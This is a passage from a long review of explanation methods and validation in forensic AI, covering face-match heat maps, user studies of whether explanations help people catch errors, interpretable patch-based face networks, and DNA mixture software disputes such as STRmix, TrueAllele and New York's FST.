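| Named facial parts | A score for each edited pair | One comparison per part, after finding out which parts matter |
| xSSAB, FGGB and Grad-CAM | Access to the network's internal calculations | Usually a few seconds or less |
| FAME | Access to the network's internal calculations | 500 steps for each picture |
| An outside vision-language model | Nothing | One request, which doesn't explain the product's match |

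In principle, anyone who can submit two pictures and get a score back can use the masking methods, but the product may reject a picture with half the face covered, or the contract may not allow thousands of test comparisons. Many searches return only a ranked list. The user can then cover one area at a time and see whether the candidate moves up or down, but can't calculate a proper map. Both tests also require the original probe, the candidate's photograph and the same software version, since a map made with a newer version would describe a different network.

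Vendors could run the faster gradient methods themselves and supply a map with each candidate. The customer would then need to know which method the vendor used, whether the map came from the same network as the match, and how well it did on insertion and deletion tests.

A defence expert without access to the product could run CorrRISE on a free network such as AdaFace, but the resulting map may not explain the product's decision. Lu and colleagues found that three research networks gave very similar maps for three pairs that all of them judged correctly. For the strangers whom ArcFace matched and AdaFace rejected, however, the maps were completely different. If the commercial product has made a mistake that the free network would not make, the free network's map will explain its own decision, not the product's. The expert can still report that another network rejected the match, as long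 as the report presents this as a separate comparison and not as an explanation of the product's match.

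## Testing whether explanations help people catch wrong matches

A heat map can be faithful to the right network without helping an investigator spot a wrong match. The only way to find out whether it helps is to test it on people. An explanation could make people more confident in the system, help them predict what it will do with other pictures, or help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An investigator checking a match needs the last of these, and experiments show that an explanation can increase confidence or improve prediction without providing it.

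### Confidence, prediction and catching errors

The clearest demonstration comes from photographs of birds. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people for 19 small studies of four explanation methods. Most people can't tell similar species apart, and the researchers hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. Two of the methods produce heat maps: Grad-CAM, described earlier, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the bird to small patches from training photographs.

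In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right:

| Explanation | Right answers that people accepted | Wrong answers that people accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |

The ratio works like a likelihood ratio. With Grad-CAM, people were only 1.08 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so their approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. With every method, people accepted most of the wrong answers, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. But the experiment had no group without explanations (such a group would have had nothing to judge), so it can't show how much trust the explanations themselves created.

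In another task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they were right 71 percent of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly. When the network was wrong, they were right 26 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Participants also tried to identify which answer the network had chosen, and for the birds it got wrong, they succeeded 54 percent of the time. For those birds, they could often work out the network's answer from the maps, but this didn't help them find the correct one.

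*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for hiding the similarity values that models such as ProtoPNet use and for presenting their example patches in a way that doesn't match the models' process. This may have made the two prototype methods look worse than they are. The criticism doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

Participants liked having explanations anyway. For high-risk uses, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 10.9 percentage points more accurate, on average. For low-risk uses, they wanted 6.2 points. A police force with the same preference could choose a less accurate product to get explanations that don't help its staff find the errors.

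Heat maps can slightly improve people's predictions of a system's behaviour. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Everyone first saw how it had handled twelve similar photographs. People who also saw heat maps for those twelve were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who did not.

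Face recognition researchers have also tested whether people find the maps appealing. *Subjective performance assessment protocol for visual explanations-based face verification explainability* describes a procedure in which people choose between maps from two methods, such as CorrRISE and FV-RISE. A vendor could win such a comparison with maps that make wrong matches more convincing.

### What 68 experiments with heat maps found

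Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments on heat maps for images. Of the 47 that compared showing a heat map with showing no explanation, 55 percent found a benefit, 70 percent found no effect and 30 percent found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many experiments had different results in different conditions.

People's task mattered more than the method that produced the maps. Maps were most reliably useful for examining the system itself, where they helped developers and lay participants notice that a network was relying on something it shouldn't, such as a feature of the background. Maps rarely helped people decide what a picture showed. They didn't help with everyday objects or similar-looking species, and they usually didn't help doctors with medical images or sonar experts looking for mines.

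When people were judging the system, maps helped mostly with its wrong answers, but when they were judging the picture, maps helped only when the system was right. In one medical study, maps helped doctors recognise disease in patients who had it but also led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. These results are a bad sign for face matching, where the reviewer judges pictures and most needs help when the system is wrong.

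People may not be using what the heat map shows. In one experiment in Müller's review, participants estimated ages from photographs of faces. Heat maps did not improve their estimates, and it made no difference whether the maps were genuine or deliberately distorted. In other experiments, well-placed maps led people to agree with the system whether or not it was right.

The review is strong evidence that heat maps are unreliable aids, but it doesn't rule out that they help trained specialists with particular tasks. At least 62 percent of the experiments used lay participants, only 9 percent used experts in the relevant field, and barely half reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

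### Hotel rooms, faces and a missing experiment

The closest published experiment to a police search involves TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts fight human trafficking by identifying the hotel in a photograph, such as one from an online advertisement. Like a face search, it returns a ranked list of similar pictures, and a person decides which ones match. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 people on a college campus and gave each two easy photographs and two hard ones. Half the participants could press a button to see which parts of two pictures had contributed most to their similarity.

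Each participant submitted a ranked list of hotels, which scored 1 if the right hotel came first, 0.5 if it came second, and 0 if it was missing. On the hard photographs, people with heat maps averaged 0.69 and took about 180 seconds, while people without them averaged 0.63 and took about 162 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Given the published margins of error, heat maps could have lowered the score by about 0.1, raised it by about 0.2, or had any effect in between. On the easy photographs, nearly everyone ranked the right hotel first, so the scores could not show whether heat maps helped.

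Seven of the 27 people who had the heat maps never opened one, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. That makes sense for measuring how the maps affect people who use them, but a buyer also pays for the staff who ignore the feature.

Participants who already understood how image search works did better on the hard photographs, although they opened about half as many maps as the others. Several of them said they compared the lamps and headboards first and then used the map to confirm what they thought. A reviewer who uses maps this way is unlikely to discover a mistake. One participant had a better method and opened the map to find out why a picture had ranked surprisingly high.

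Few experiments have shown explanations to people who are matching faces. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It treats the similarity score as an explanation of the system's "match" or "mismatch". The 75 participants judged 160 pairs, half of them with the score. Seeing the score raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but the gain came entirely from pairs the system had got right. On the twelve pairs it had got wrong, people did slightly worse with the score, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

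Two other experiments used faces for different tasks. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people tried to tell real photographs from computer-generated ones. Heat maps did not improve their accuracy, which stayed around 56 percent. People did better with the system's decision alone than with the decision and a map.

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested whether heat maps could reveal a badly trained face recognition model. They trained one model on a balanced set of synthetic faces. In the training set for a second model, light-skinned faces appeared only from the front, and in the set for a third, dark-skinned faces did. Forty people then compared heat maps from the balanced model with maps from one of the biased ones. They chose the balanced model over the one with restricted dark-skinned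 faces 53 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. When the restricted faces were light-skinned, they chose the biased model 58 percent of the time. This result is discouraging for faces because Müller found heat maps most useful in this kind of task, where people look for faults in a system.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether heat maps or written explanations help people catch wrong face, fingerprint or voice matches. Some tools could already be tested this way. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) describes a voice comparison system that reports on features such as voice quality and recording conditions, which an examiner could check against the recordings. For now, a vendor who claims that explanations help reviewers catch false matches has to rely on evidence from other tasks, and most of that evidence is against the claim.

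### Does an explanation make a face match easier to check?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a reason for these disappointing results. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only if it makes the system's answer easier to check. (They call this verification, but here that word means a one-to-one comparison.)

Their main example is a maze. A system reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether that's true. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. Even a system that is often wrong becomes useful, because the person can accept the good paths and solve the maze only when a path is bad.

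Most explanations describe how the system reached its answer and leave the person to work out whether the answer is right. Suppose a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words "the special effects wowed me". The system may really have relied on those words, but the reviewer could still have hated the film.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 experimental results. In five, people working with the system and its explanations clearly did better than either the people or the system alone. Those five were also the only results in which the explanations let people check the answer. In three of the other 24, people and system together also did better than either alone, but the system's answer and confidence may have been enough without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after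 the results were known. Their standard is also stricter than a police force needs. If the force requires human review anyway, a feature that helps reviewers catch more errors may be worth having even if the reviewers never outperform the system.

It is hard for an explanation to help with a face match because the reviewer already has both pictures. In the maze, the drawn path saves the person a long search, but a map that highlights two noses saves the reviewer very little searching, since anyone can find a nose. The map doesn't help with the difficult part, which is judging whether the noses are the same and how many other people have one like them.

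Explanations of differences should be more useful than explanations of similarities. If a system flags that the man in the probe has attached earlobes and the candidate does not, a reviewer can check this in seconds. If both pictures are clear and the difference is real, it rules out the match. Few similarities are that decisive. But the wrong matches described in the previous section suggest that current tools flag few differences when they are wrong.

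Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the system must find the exit with the shortest path. They predict that drawing the path to the chosen exit won't help much, because the person still has to work out the paths to the other two. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would let the person compare them. A face search has the same problem on a much larger scale. An explanation of why Baker resembles the probe doesn't show whether someone else resembles it more, and if Adams is missing from the gallery, even comparing every candidate won't reveal him.

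Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. This conflicts with much of the research on heat maps. An outside language model that can't explain a product's match may still point out a mole that appears in only one of the pictures. The reviewer can then look for the mole and perhaps reject the match. A lawyer who wants to know how the product reached its answer still needs a faithful explanation.

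### Where explanations have helped

The strongest evidence against Fok and Weld comes from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), in which people used heat maps and confidence scores to decide whether a network had correctly labelled pictures of everyday objects. The people and the network together were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the network alone, and the heat maps accounted for about half of the gain. (Müller nevertheless counts this study among the experiments in which maps did not help with everyday objects.) People know what everyday objects look like and could use that knowledge to check the label, even though the maps didn't prove that it was right.

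Strangers' faces are probably more like the dogs in the same study. When pictures of dog breeds were designed to fool the network, people caught its mistakes best with a confidence score and no visual explanation.

Matched example images did better than heat maps. On everyday objects, people were most accurate when they saw the three training pictures most similar, by the network's measure, to the one they were judging. These examples were also among the best aids for ordinary pictures of dogs. Similarly, Müller found that plain heat maps did worse in 76 percent of the 25 experiments that compared them with extended versions or other types of explanation.

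A face recognition product could offer something similar by showing the reviewer several people who look like the probe but are known to be someone else. If three of them resemble the probe as closely as the candidate does, the candidate's resemblance is weak evidence of a match. The product would have to label these people clearly as non-matches and keep them off the candidate list. Nobody seems to have tested this on face matches.

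Explanations can also expose a mistake in how the system processed a picture. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer system that bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. Estrada-Real and colleagues could tell from a written explanation that a model had probably compared the wrong face in the crowded photograph described earlier. *Interpretable Deep Learning-Based Forensic Iris Segmentation and Recognition* (2021) applies the idea to the eyes of dead people. Its display lets an examiner see whether a match score might reflect an error in finding the iris, but the researchers had no suitable benchmark for measuring how well the display works. Such features could help people catch a wrong crop or a pasted-in eye, but they won't expose a lookalike whose picture the system processed correctly.

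Heat maps may be more useful in training than in casework. Müller describes experiments in which people were given maps as feedback while they learned to tell similar categories apart. They later did better on a test than people who had trained without maps. A police force could try training reviewers this way, using pairs of faces whose identities it knows.

### A test to run before buying an explanation feature

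An agency can test whether explanations help its own staff catch wrong matches. It can give reviewers some matches it knows are wrong, show explanations to only half of the reviewers, and count how many errors each group catches.

1. Use the product itself to create the errors. Take pictures of people whose identities are certain, remove those people from a copy of the gallery, and run the searches. The top candidates will be wrong in the way that real mistakes are wrong. Other searches, with the right person left in the gallery, will supply the correct matches.
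2. Make the pictures as difficult as those in real cases. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) reports that people are worse at judging whether a system's suggestion is right when the task is harder. If the pictures are too easy, both groups will catch nearly everything.
3. Assign reviewers to the groups at random. Both groups should see the same pairs and have the same scores, instructions and time that they would have at work. If there are enough reviewers, a third group should see maps taken from unrelated pairs. If those maps work just as well, the content of the real ones isn't what helps.
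4. Use a realistic mix of right and wrong matches, and don't tell reviewers what it is. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people became readier to answer "match" when only 5 or 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches. The agency could hide the test cases in ordinary work, as long as a supervisor withdraws each one before anyone acts on it.
5. Count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who never open an explanation.

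The main result is the share of planted errors each group catches, but the agency also needs the share of correct matches each group accepts. Suppose the reviewers without explanations perform like the volunteers Edakoth and colleagues tested on the hardest false matches, catching 79 of 100 planted errors and accepting 67 of 100 correct matches, while the reviewers with explanations catch 84 errors but accept only 51 correct matches. Both groups are about 3.2 times as likely to answer "same person" for a correct match as for a wrong one. The explanations have made reviewers more cautious but no better at telling faces apart, and the agency could probably have achieved the same result by asking them to be stricter.

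The test also needs many reviewers. Suppose each one sees 20 planted errors, people without explanations miss 21 percent of them, and individual reviewers' true miss rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The agency would need about 24 reviewers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a feature that halves missed errors, at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need about 55 in each group to detect a feature that cuts missed errors by a third. Smaller agencies would have to run the test together.

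The same test can compare the feature with cheaper changes, such as a second reviewer or showing the system's answer only on request, which Kokje and colleagues have tried in face matching. Before it sees any results, the agency should decide how large an improvement would justify the purchase. It should also repeat the test after a major software update, because the new version may make different mistakes.

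## Using models whose steps can be inspected

Explanations added after a match have a poor record, so some researchers would rather replace the systems that need them with inherently interpretable models, which people can follow step by step without a separate explanation. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), the law professor Garrett and the computer scientist Rudin argue that any AI that police and courts use should be interpretable unless the government has strong evidence for an exception. Their earlier article, *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), applied the argument to DNA mixtures and face recognition, which are very different tests of it.

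### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

The simplest example in *The Right to a Glass Box* is a points sheet from New Mexico for estimating whether an arrested person will commit another crime. Being 22 or younger adds 2 points, a pending charge adds 3 and a prior misdemeanour conviction adds 1. Other items bring the maximum to 13. A 20-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction scores 6. If the pending charge is a clerk's mistake, the person's lawyer can see that the score should be 3. Garrett and Rudin think being able to spot such mistakes matters a great deal, because criminal records contain many errors and an opaque model can hide their effects.

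Garrett and Rudin call it a myth that readable models are less accurate. They cite studies, several of them Rudin's own, in which very simple models predicted future arrests as well as complicated ones. One theory is that reoffending depends heavily on chance, which limits how well any model can predict it. If so, many models would perform about equally well, and at least one of them would probably be simple.

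Many researchers still expect a trade-off between capability and transparency. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, which is about forensic comparison, says that making algorithms more capable often makes them less transparent. Others accept opacity because people can test a system without understanding it, or because human judgement is hard to inspect too. According to Durán and colleagues, a more practical problem is that most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and able to produce likelihood ratios.

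Garrett and Rudin concede that neural networks currently work best for images and sound. Their evidence about simple models comes from data that fit in a table, such as ages and numbers of convictions. The theory about chance doesn't help much here either, because two clear photographs either show the same person or they don't. Good networks already get nearly all such pairs right, so there is less reason to expect a points sheet to be as accurate.

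For images, they rely on neural networks designed so that people can inspect their steps. Their main example is ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that identifies a red-bellied woodpecker by matching its red cap to a patch of a training photograph, and is as accurate as conventional networks. But ProtoPNet was one of the models whose wrong answers people mostly accepted in the HIVE experiments described earlier. Ozturk and colleagues add that it can only recognise categories from its training data, so it couldn't compare two people who weren't in that data.

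### A face score that adds up from small squares

Ozturk and colleagues designed a face network without that limitation. It works like this:

1. The software cuts each face picture, which is 112 pixels wide and 112 high, into 33 overlapping squares. Each is 28 by 28 pixels, large enough to hold one eye. It leaves out the corners of the picture.
2. A network turns each square into an embedding of 512 numbers, without seeing the rest of the face.
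3. The software averages the 33 embeddings to get one embedding for the whole face.
4. It compares the two faces' averages in the usual way, with cosine similarity.

Because of the averaging, the final score can be split exactly into known contributions from every possible pair of squares, one from each picture. There are 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs.

Suppose each face has only two squares, an eye and a mouth, with two numbers in each embedding. The probe's eye is (3, 1) and its mouth is (0, 3), which add up to (3, 4). The candidate's eye is (3, 1) and his mouth is (1, 2), which add up to (4, 3). (Adding gives the same similarity as averaging.) Both totals have length 5, so we multiply each pair of squares and divide by 5 × 5 = 25:

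| | Candidate's eye | Candidate's mouth |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe's eye** | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **Probe's mouth** | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The four contributions add up to the whole score of 0.96, so there is no need to cover parts of the face and guess from the results. Rotating the embeddings disrupted the slot-by-slot explanations described earlier, but it would leave all four of these numbers unchanged.

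Ozturk and colleagues tested the design on seven sets of photographs, beside ArcFace and AdaFace networks with the same basic architecture and training pictures. They also built a version with five larger squares, each 56 by 56 pixels. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each network judged correctly, where guessing would score about 50:

| Photographs | ArcFace | AdaFace | 28-pixel squares | 56-pixel squares |
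|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Front view against side view | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Different lighting | 84.4 | 84.5 | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| Different facial hair | 93.7 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 96.5 |
| Average of all seven sets | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.7 |

On these tests, Garrett and Rudin's claim holds even for faces. The larger squares did slightly better than either conventional network, and the smaller ones did about as well. The comparison is a little generous, because Ozturk and colleagues trained three versions of each design and the table shows only the one with the best average. The tests also covered only one-to-one comparisons, so they don't show how many strangers a search of a large gallery would return.

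An earlier design by the same researchers was easier to follow but less accurate. It compared each square only with the one in the same position in the other image, such as eyes with eyes, then added up the scores using fixed weights. With 28-pixel squares, it was wrong 6.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 4.9 percent for ArcFace. Comparing each square with every square in the other image closed nearly all of that gap.

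Part of the score therefore comes from comparisons no examiner would make. In the toy example, a third of the score comes from comparing an eye with a mouth. In real pairs showing the same person, a square's closest counterpart was in the same position only 46 percent of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and 20 percent when one picture was from the side. Some of these mismatches are reasonable, since turning the head moves an eye into a neighbouring square. But an examiner who expects a list of matching features will instead get 1,089 numbers, many of them comparing unrelated parts.

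### What an examiner learns from one square

This method is useful because nothing outside a square can affect that square's embedding. Not every patch-based system guarantees this. xCos, an older system, also scores each part of the face, but its network processes the whole picture first, so the score for an eye could depend on the chin.

If much of a match score comes from squares that contain a cap, or eyes that an operator pasted in, the examiner can see this directly. They can leave those squares out and recalculate the score from the rest. With a conventional network, they would have to cover the cap, and the covering itself could distort the result.

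On an ordinary processor, the network with the smaller squares took 0.29 seconds to compare two pictures and produce a map, while xFace took about a minute. The network's maps scored 0.82 on the insertion test and 0.20 on the deletion test. Both scores were better than xFace's, although the two methods were explaining different networks.

The system is still as opaque as before within each square. A network with about a hundred layers turns 784 pixels into 512 numbers, and nobody can say whether those numbers reflect the fold of the eyelid, the colour of the iris or a shadow. The examiner can see where the similarity is, but doesn't know which features produce it or, as with a heat map, how unusual it is.

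### How software interprets a DNA mixture

DNA analysis comes much closer to the kind of model Garrett and Rudin want. Laboratories look at places in a person's DNA, called loci, where a short sequence repeats and the number of repeats varies between people. Everyone has two versions of each locus, called alleles, one from each parent. Someone whose versions have 14 and 15 repeats has the alleles 14 and 15. The laboratory makes many copies of the DNA and produces a chart with a peak for each allele. The peak's height reflects how much of that allele was in the sample.

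A DNA mixture is a sample with DNA from more than one person, such as a swab from a door handle. One person produces one or two peaks at each locus, and two people produce up to four. The peaks don't show which person they came from, and with very little DNA some of them are misleading. *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* describes alleles that fail to appear (drop-out), stray alleles that appear (drop-in), and pairs of peaks from one person that should be about the same height but aren't.

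*First impressions matter* reports that some older methods calculated how rare a result was only after the analyst had settled on one interpretation of the peaks, which could bias the answer. Probabilistic genotyping software considers many interpretations at once. STRmix, one of the main programs, generates millions of hypothetical DNA profiles and checks how well they explain the peaks, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). The software then compares two hypotheses, usually the hypothesis that the suspect and some unknown people left the DNA with the hypothesis that only unknown people did.

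Suppose two people left DNA, and one locus has four equally tall peaks, for alleles 14, 15, 16 and 17. The suspect has 14 and 15. Each of the four alleles makes up a tenth of the alleles at that locus in the population, and no allele has dropped out or in.

- If the suspect contributed, the other person must have 16 and 17. The chance that a random person has that pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02.
- If he didn't, two strangers must have the four alleles between them. There are six ways to divide the alleles between a first and a second person, each with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the total is 0.0024.

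The likelihood ratio for this locus is 0.02 divided by 0.0024, or about 8.3. The software multiplies the ratios for all the loci, so ten loci like this one would give about 1.6 billion.

Suppose the peaks for 14 and 15 are tall and the other two are short. A program that uses peak heights can conclude that the tall pair came from one person and the short pair from another. Only one of the six divisions is possible, and the ratio rises from 8.3 to 50. Over ten such loci, this one modelling choice would multiply the result by about 60 million.

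The other assumptions are just as easy to list. The analyst must estimate how many people contributed. The model uses rates for drop-out and drop-in, and the frequency of each allele. It also treats the loci as independent, which is why it can multiply their ratios. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) adds that most programs assume the contributors are unrelated and from the same ethnic group, which would be wrong if two brothers had used the door handle.

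A defence expert can question any of these assumptions, change it and recalculate the ratio, but a face recognition network has no comparable list of assumptions.

### One sample, 24 or 1.2 million

Two programs can disagree even when their equations are understood. In a federal drug case in California, analysts used STRmix and a rival program, TrueAllele, on DNA from the same package. Both results favoured the defendant. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that STRmix calculated the evidence to be 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed DNA than if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

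If the odds were even beforehand, a ratio of 24 leaves a 4 percent chance that the man's DNA was on the package, and a ratio of 1.2 million leaves less than one chance in a million. On the verbal scale that New York City's crime laboratory used, the first result is "moderate" support and the second is "very strong".

Thompson went through the results locus by locus. He traced the gap to small differences in the models and their settings, in each person's estimated share of the DNA, and in the analytical threshold (the height below which a program ignores a peak). He also found that TrueAllele used an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some loci.

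The makers of TrueAllele think the threshold explains nearly everything. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, report that STRmix worked from 24 peaks and TrueAllele, which doesn't need a threshold, from 210. (Perlin works for the company that sells TrueAllele.) They ran STRmix again with different thresholds:

| Threshold (in units of peak height) | Peaks above it | Likelihood ratio in favour of the defendant |
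|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (the original analysis) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

Perlin and his co-authors conclude that more data gave more information. Their figures mostly support this, but lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 added 16 peaks and cut the ratio to about a sixth of its previous value. Some of the smallest peaks may have been noise, or real evidence that pointed the other way. Analysts use a threshold because they often can't tell noise from real evidence.

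Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024) defended STRmix in a commentary on the same article. They object to Thompson's suggestion of varying the threshold in casework. They argue that a laboratory should set its threshold according to whether peaks of that height are reliable, which the resulting ratios can't show. They have a point, since an analyst who tried several thresholds could pick the most convenient ratio. But a court told only that the ratio is 24 won't know that it could have been 30 million with a different setting.

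Matthews and colleagues explain that there is generally no true likelihood ratio to compare the software's result with, even when a laboratory mixes the sample itself and knows whose DNA is in it. Tests can show whether a program tends to separate contributors from other people, but not whether 24 or 1.2 million was right for this package.

Such large gaps may be unusual. Perlin and his co-authors say that STRmix and TrueAllele often agree when there is plenty of DNA. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that for mixtures, STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix generally gave ratios within a factor of ten of each other. In the California case, the disagreement did the defendant little harm. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement on the rest.

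The exchange also shows that a closed product can remain opaque even when its equations are public. Perlin and his co-authors say Thompson speculated at length about why TrueAllele had given two possible genotypes a probability of zero, when it had actually given them probabilities of 0.00022 and 0.00018.

### What reviewers found in the source code

The most revealing review of forensic software so far examined the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's crime laboratory developed in 2010 to interpret DNA mixtures. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017, and for years refused to let defence experts see the code.

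Without access to FST's code, defence lawyers first built their own version from what they knew of the method, according to an account published by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. Its answers matched FST's in many cases but not in others, and the lawyers couldn't tell which program was wrong. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to hand over the code.

The reviewers found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. At each locus, it added up the frequencies of the alleles found in the sample. If the total was at least 97 percent in any of four reference populations, the function removed the locus from the calculation. Most people's alleles would be among those found at such a locus, so it provides little evidence about whether they contributed to the sample. But if a suspect has a rare allele that is missing from the sample, the locus is evidence that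 he did not contribute, and the function discarded that evidence.

The laboratory had added the function in 2011 without telling the state's forensic science commission, which had already approved the software. An official later swore that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program."

Matthews and colleagues tested this by running FST on the laboratory's 439 test mixtures with the function on and off. Several of the researchers work for defence organisations, and one had carried out the court-ordered review. The function removed at least one locus in 104 mixtures, nearly a quarter. They then compared 40 of those mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. In five comparisons, switching the function on changed a result that had favoured the non-contributor into one that falsely implicated them. In four others, it corrected a false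 inclusion.

Matthews and colleagues say that the function skewed the ratios of innocent people towards inclusion, but their tables show a total of 23 false inclusions whether it was on or off. The function didn't make FST noticeably worse at telling contributors from other people, but it did change the answer for a few individuals, who had no means of finding out. The direction of the effect also varies. In three-person mixtures, removing a locus with six different peaks helps the suspect on average, while removing one with five hurts him.

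A validation study that reported only overall error rates could easily have missed this. Reading the code revealed the function, and running the code on known samples showed how much the function mattered. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants, and described the change as a sloppy fix for another problem.

The judge later unsealed the code, and *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes how ProPublica obtained and published it. By then, New York was already replacing FST with STRmix. In 2019 a New York trial judge ruled that relying on FST had been an error and suggested reviewing convictions that resulted from it.

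The case is an argument against secrecy, although Garrett and Rudin use it to argue for interpretable models. FST was not a neural network, and its developers had published its method, but the program did something the published method didn't mention. Garrett and Rudin also cite New Jersey's Alcotest breathalyser, in which outside reviewers found significant errors after a court ordered the manufacturer to disclose the code.

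Later disputes have been less conclusive. In 2021, a New Jersey appeal court ordered access to TrueAllele's code if the prosecution wanted to use its results. Other courts had refused similar requests, according to a list kept by TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, which is sympathetic to the company, says Cybergenetics had already let some defence experts review the code, but access alone does not show whether they found anything wrong.

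Paul Caneiro was charged with murdering four members of a family, and his defence argued that STRmix's code was unreliable. The defence's computer scientists told the court that a comprehensive review was essential, but none of them completed one for the hearing. They only read the supporting documents, which they called inadequate. The State of New Jersey replied in its brief that code review had not revealed catastrophic errors in STRmix, and that most of the defence experts had never tried the program. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the Superior Court of New Jersey found STRmix reliable in March 2025. The ruling is not evidence that the code is free of mistakes like FST's, since nobody had presented a completed review.

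Someone who has only a DNA report can examine its assumptions without reading any code. They can ask the laboratory for the number of contributors it assumed, the threshold, the reference population, whether the model allows for relatives, and any loci the program left out. They can then ask the laboratory to repeat the calculation with each disputed assumption changed and to report every result. If the ratio stays in the millions, the dispute hardly matters. If it drops from 30 million to just 24, the lawyers know which assumption to argue about, but they can't tell from the calculation which number to believe.

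## Relying on tests when no explanation is available

A DNA examiner can list the assumptions behind a likelihood ratio, but there is no such list for face and voice networks. The people who use them therefore rely mostly on validation, which means measuring a system's errors on samples whose true source is known. Similarly, most people take an umbrella when the forecast predicts rain, although few could explain how the weather service arrived at it. Durán and colleagues use this example to argue that a court can be justified in relying on a face or voice comparison that nobody can fully explain. However, validation measures errors under particular conditions, and the conditions of the case may be different.

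### Reasons to believe an unexplained answer

Durán, of Delft University of Technology, and his co-authors at the Netherlands Forensic Institute hold a view called computational reliabilism. It says we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if we have good grounds to think the algorithm is reliable, even if it makes occasional mistakes. In forensic work the output is the likelihood ratio, so an examiner can trust a ratio of 430 without yet claiming that the suspect is the man in the picture.

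They sort the possible grounds into three types of "reliability indicator":

- Technical indicators cover how well the software performs and how carefully its developers built it. They include error rates, test data that resemble the case, code review, and whether the answer stays the same when the examiner repeats the comparison with a different sample of data.
- Scientific indicators are reasons to think the input contains the answer at all.
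- Societal indicators include peer review, open debate among specialists, agreed standards and certified examiners.

Their test case is a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who reported that a network could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with 89.51 percent accuracy. But the technical evidence is poor. The photographs of criminals came from police and the others came from the web, so the network may have learned to tell two kinds of photograph apart. The scientific evidence is worse, since the idea that a face reveals criminal tendencies belongs to long-discredited theories such as phrenology. The study also had not passed peer review or been accepted in the field, which a judge could have found out without understanding the method.

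Even if Wu and Zhang had shown that the network relied on the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose, we would still have no reason to believe its results. Durán and colleagues think that face and voice comparison easily passes the scientific test, because everyone knows from daily life that faces and voices identify people. This is true of the task in general, but only a technical test on similar pictures can establish whether a blurred face twenty pixels wide holds enough information to identify anyone.

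Durán and colleagues admit that there is no objective way to weigh the indicators against each other. With a closed product, many indicators are also unavailable, and the few that remain can have too much influence, a problem they call the "tyranny of the few". They suggest relying more on societal indicators in such cases and involving experts in the final decision. This is the weakest part of their argument, because approval by specialists is good evidence only if they could examine what they approved. New York's DNA program had the approval of the state's forensic science commission when the laboratory added the undisclosed function described earlier.

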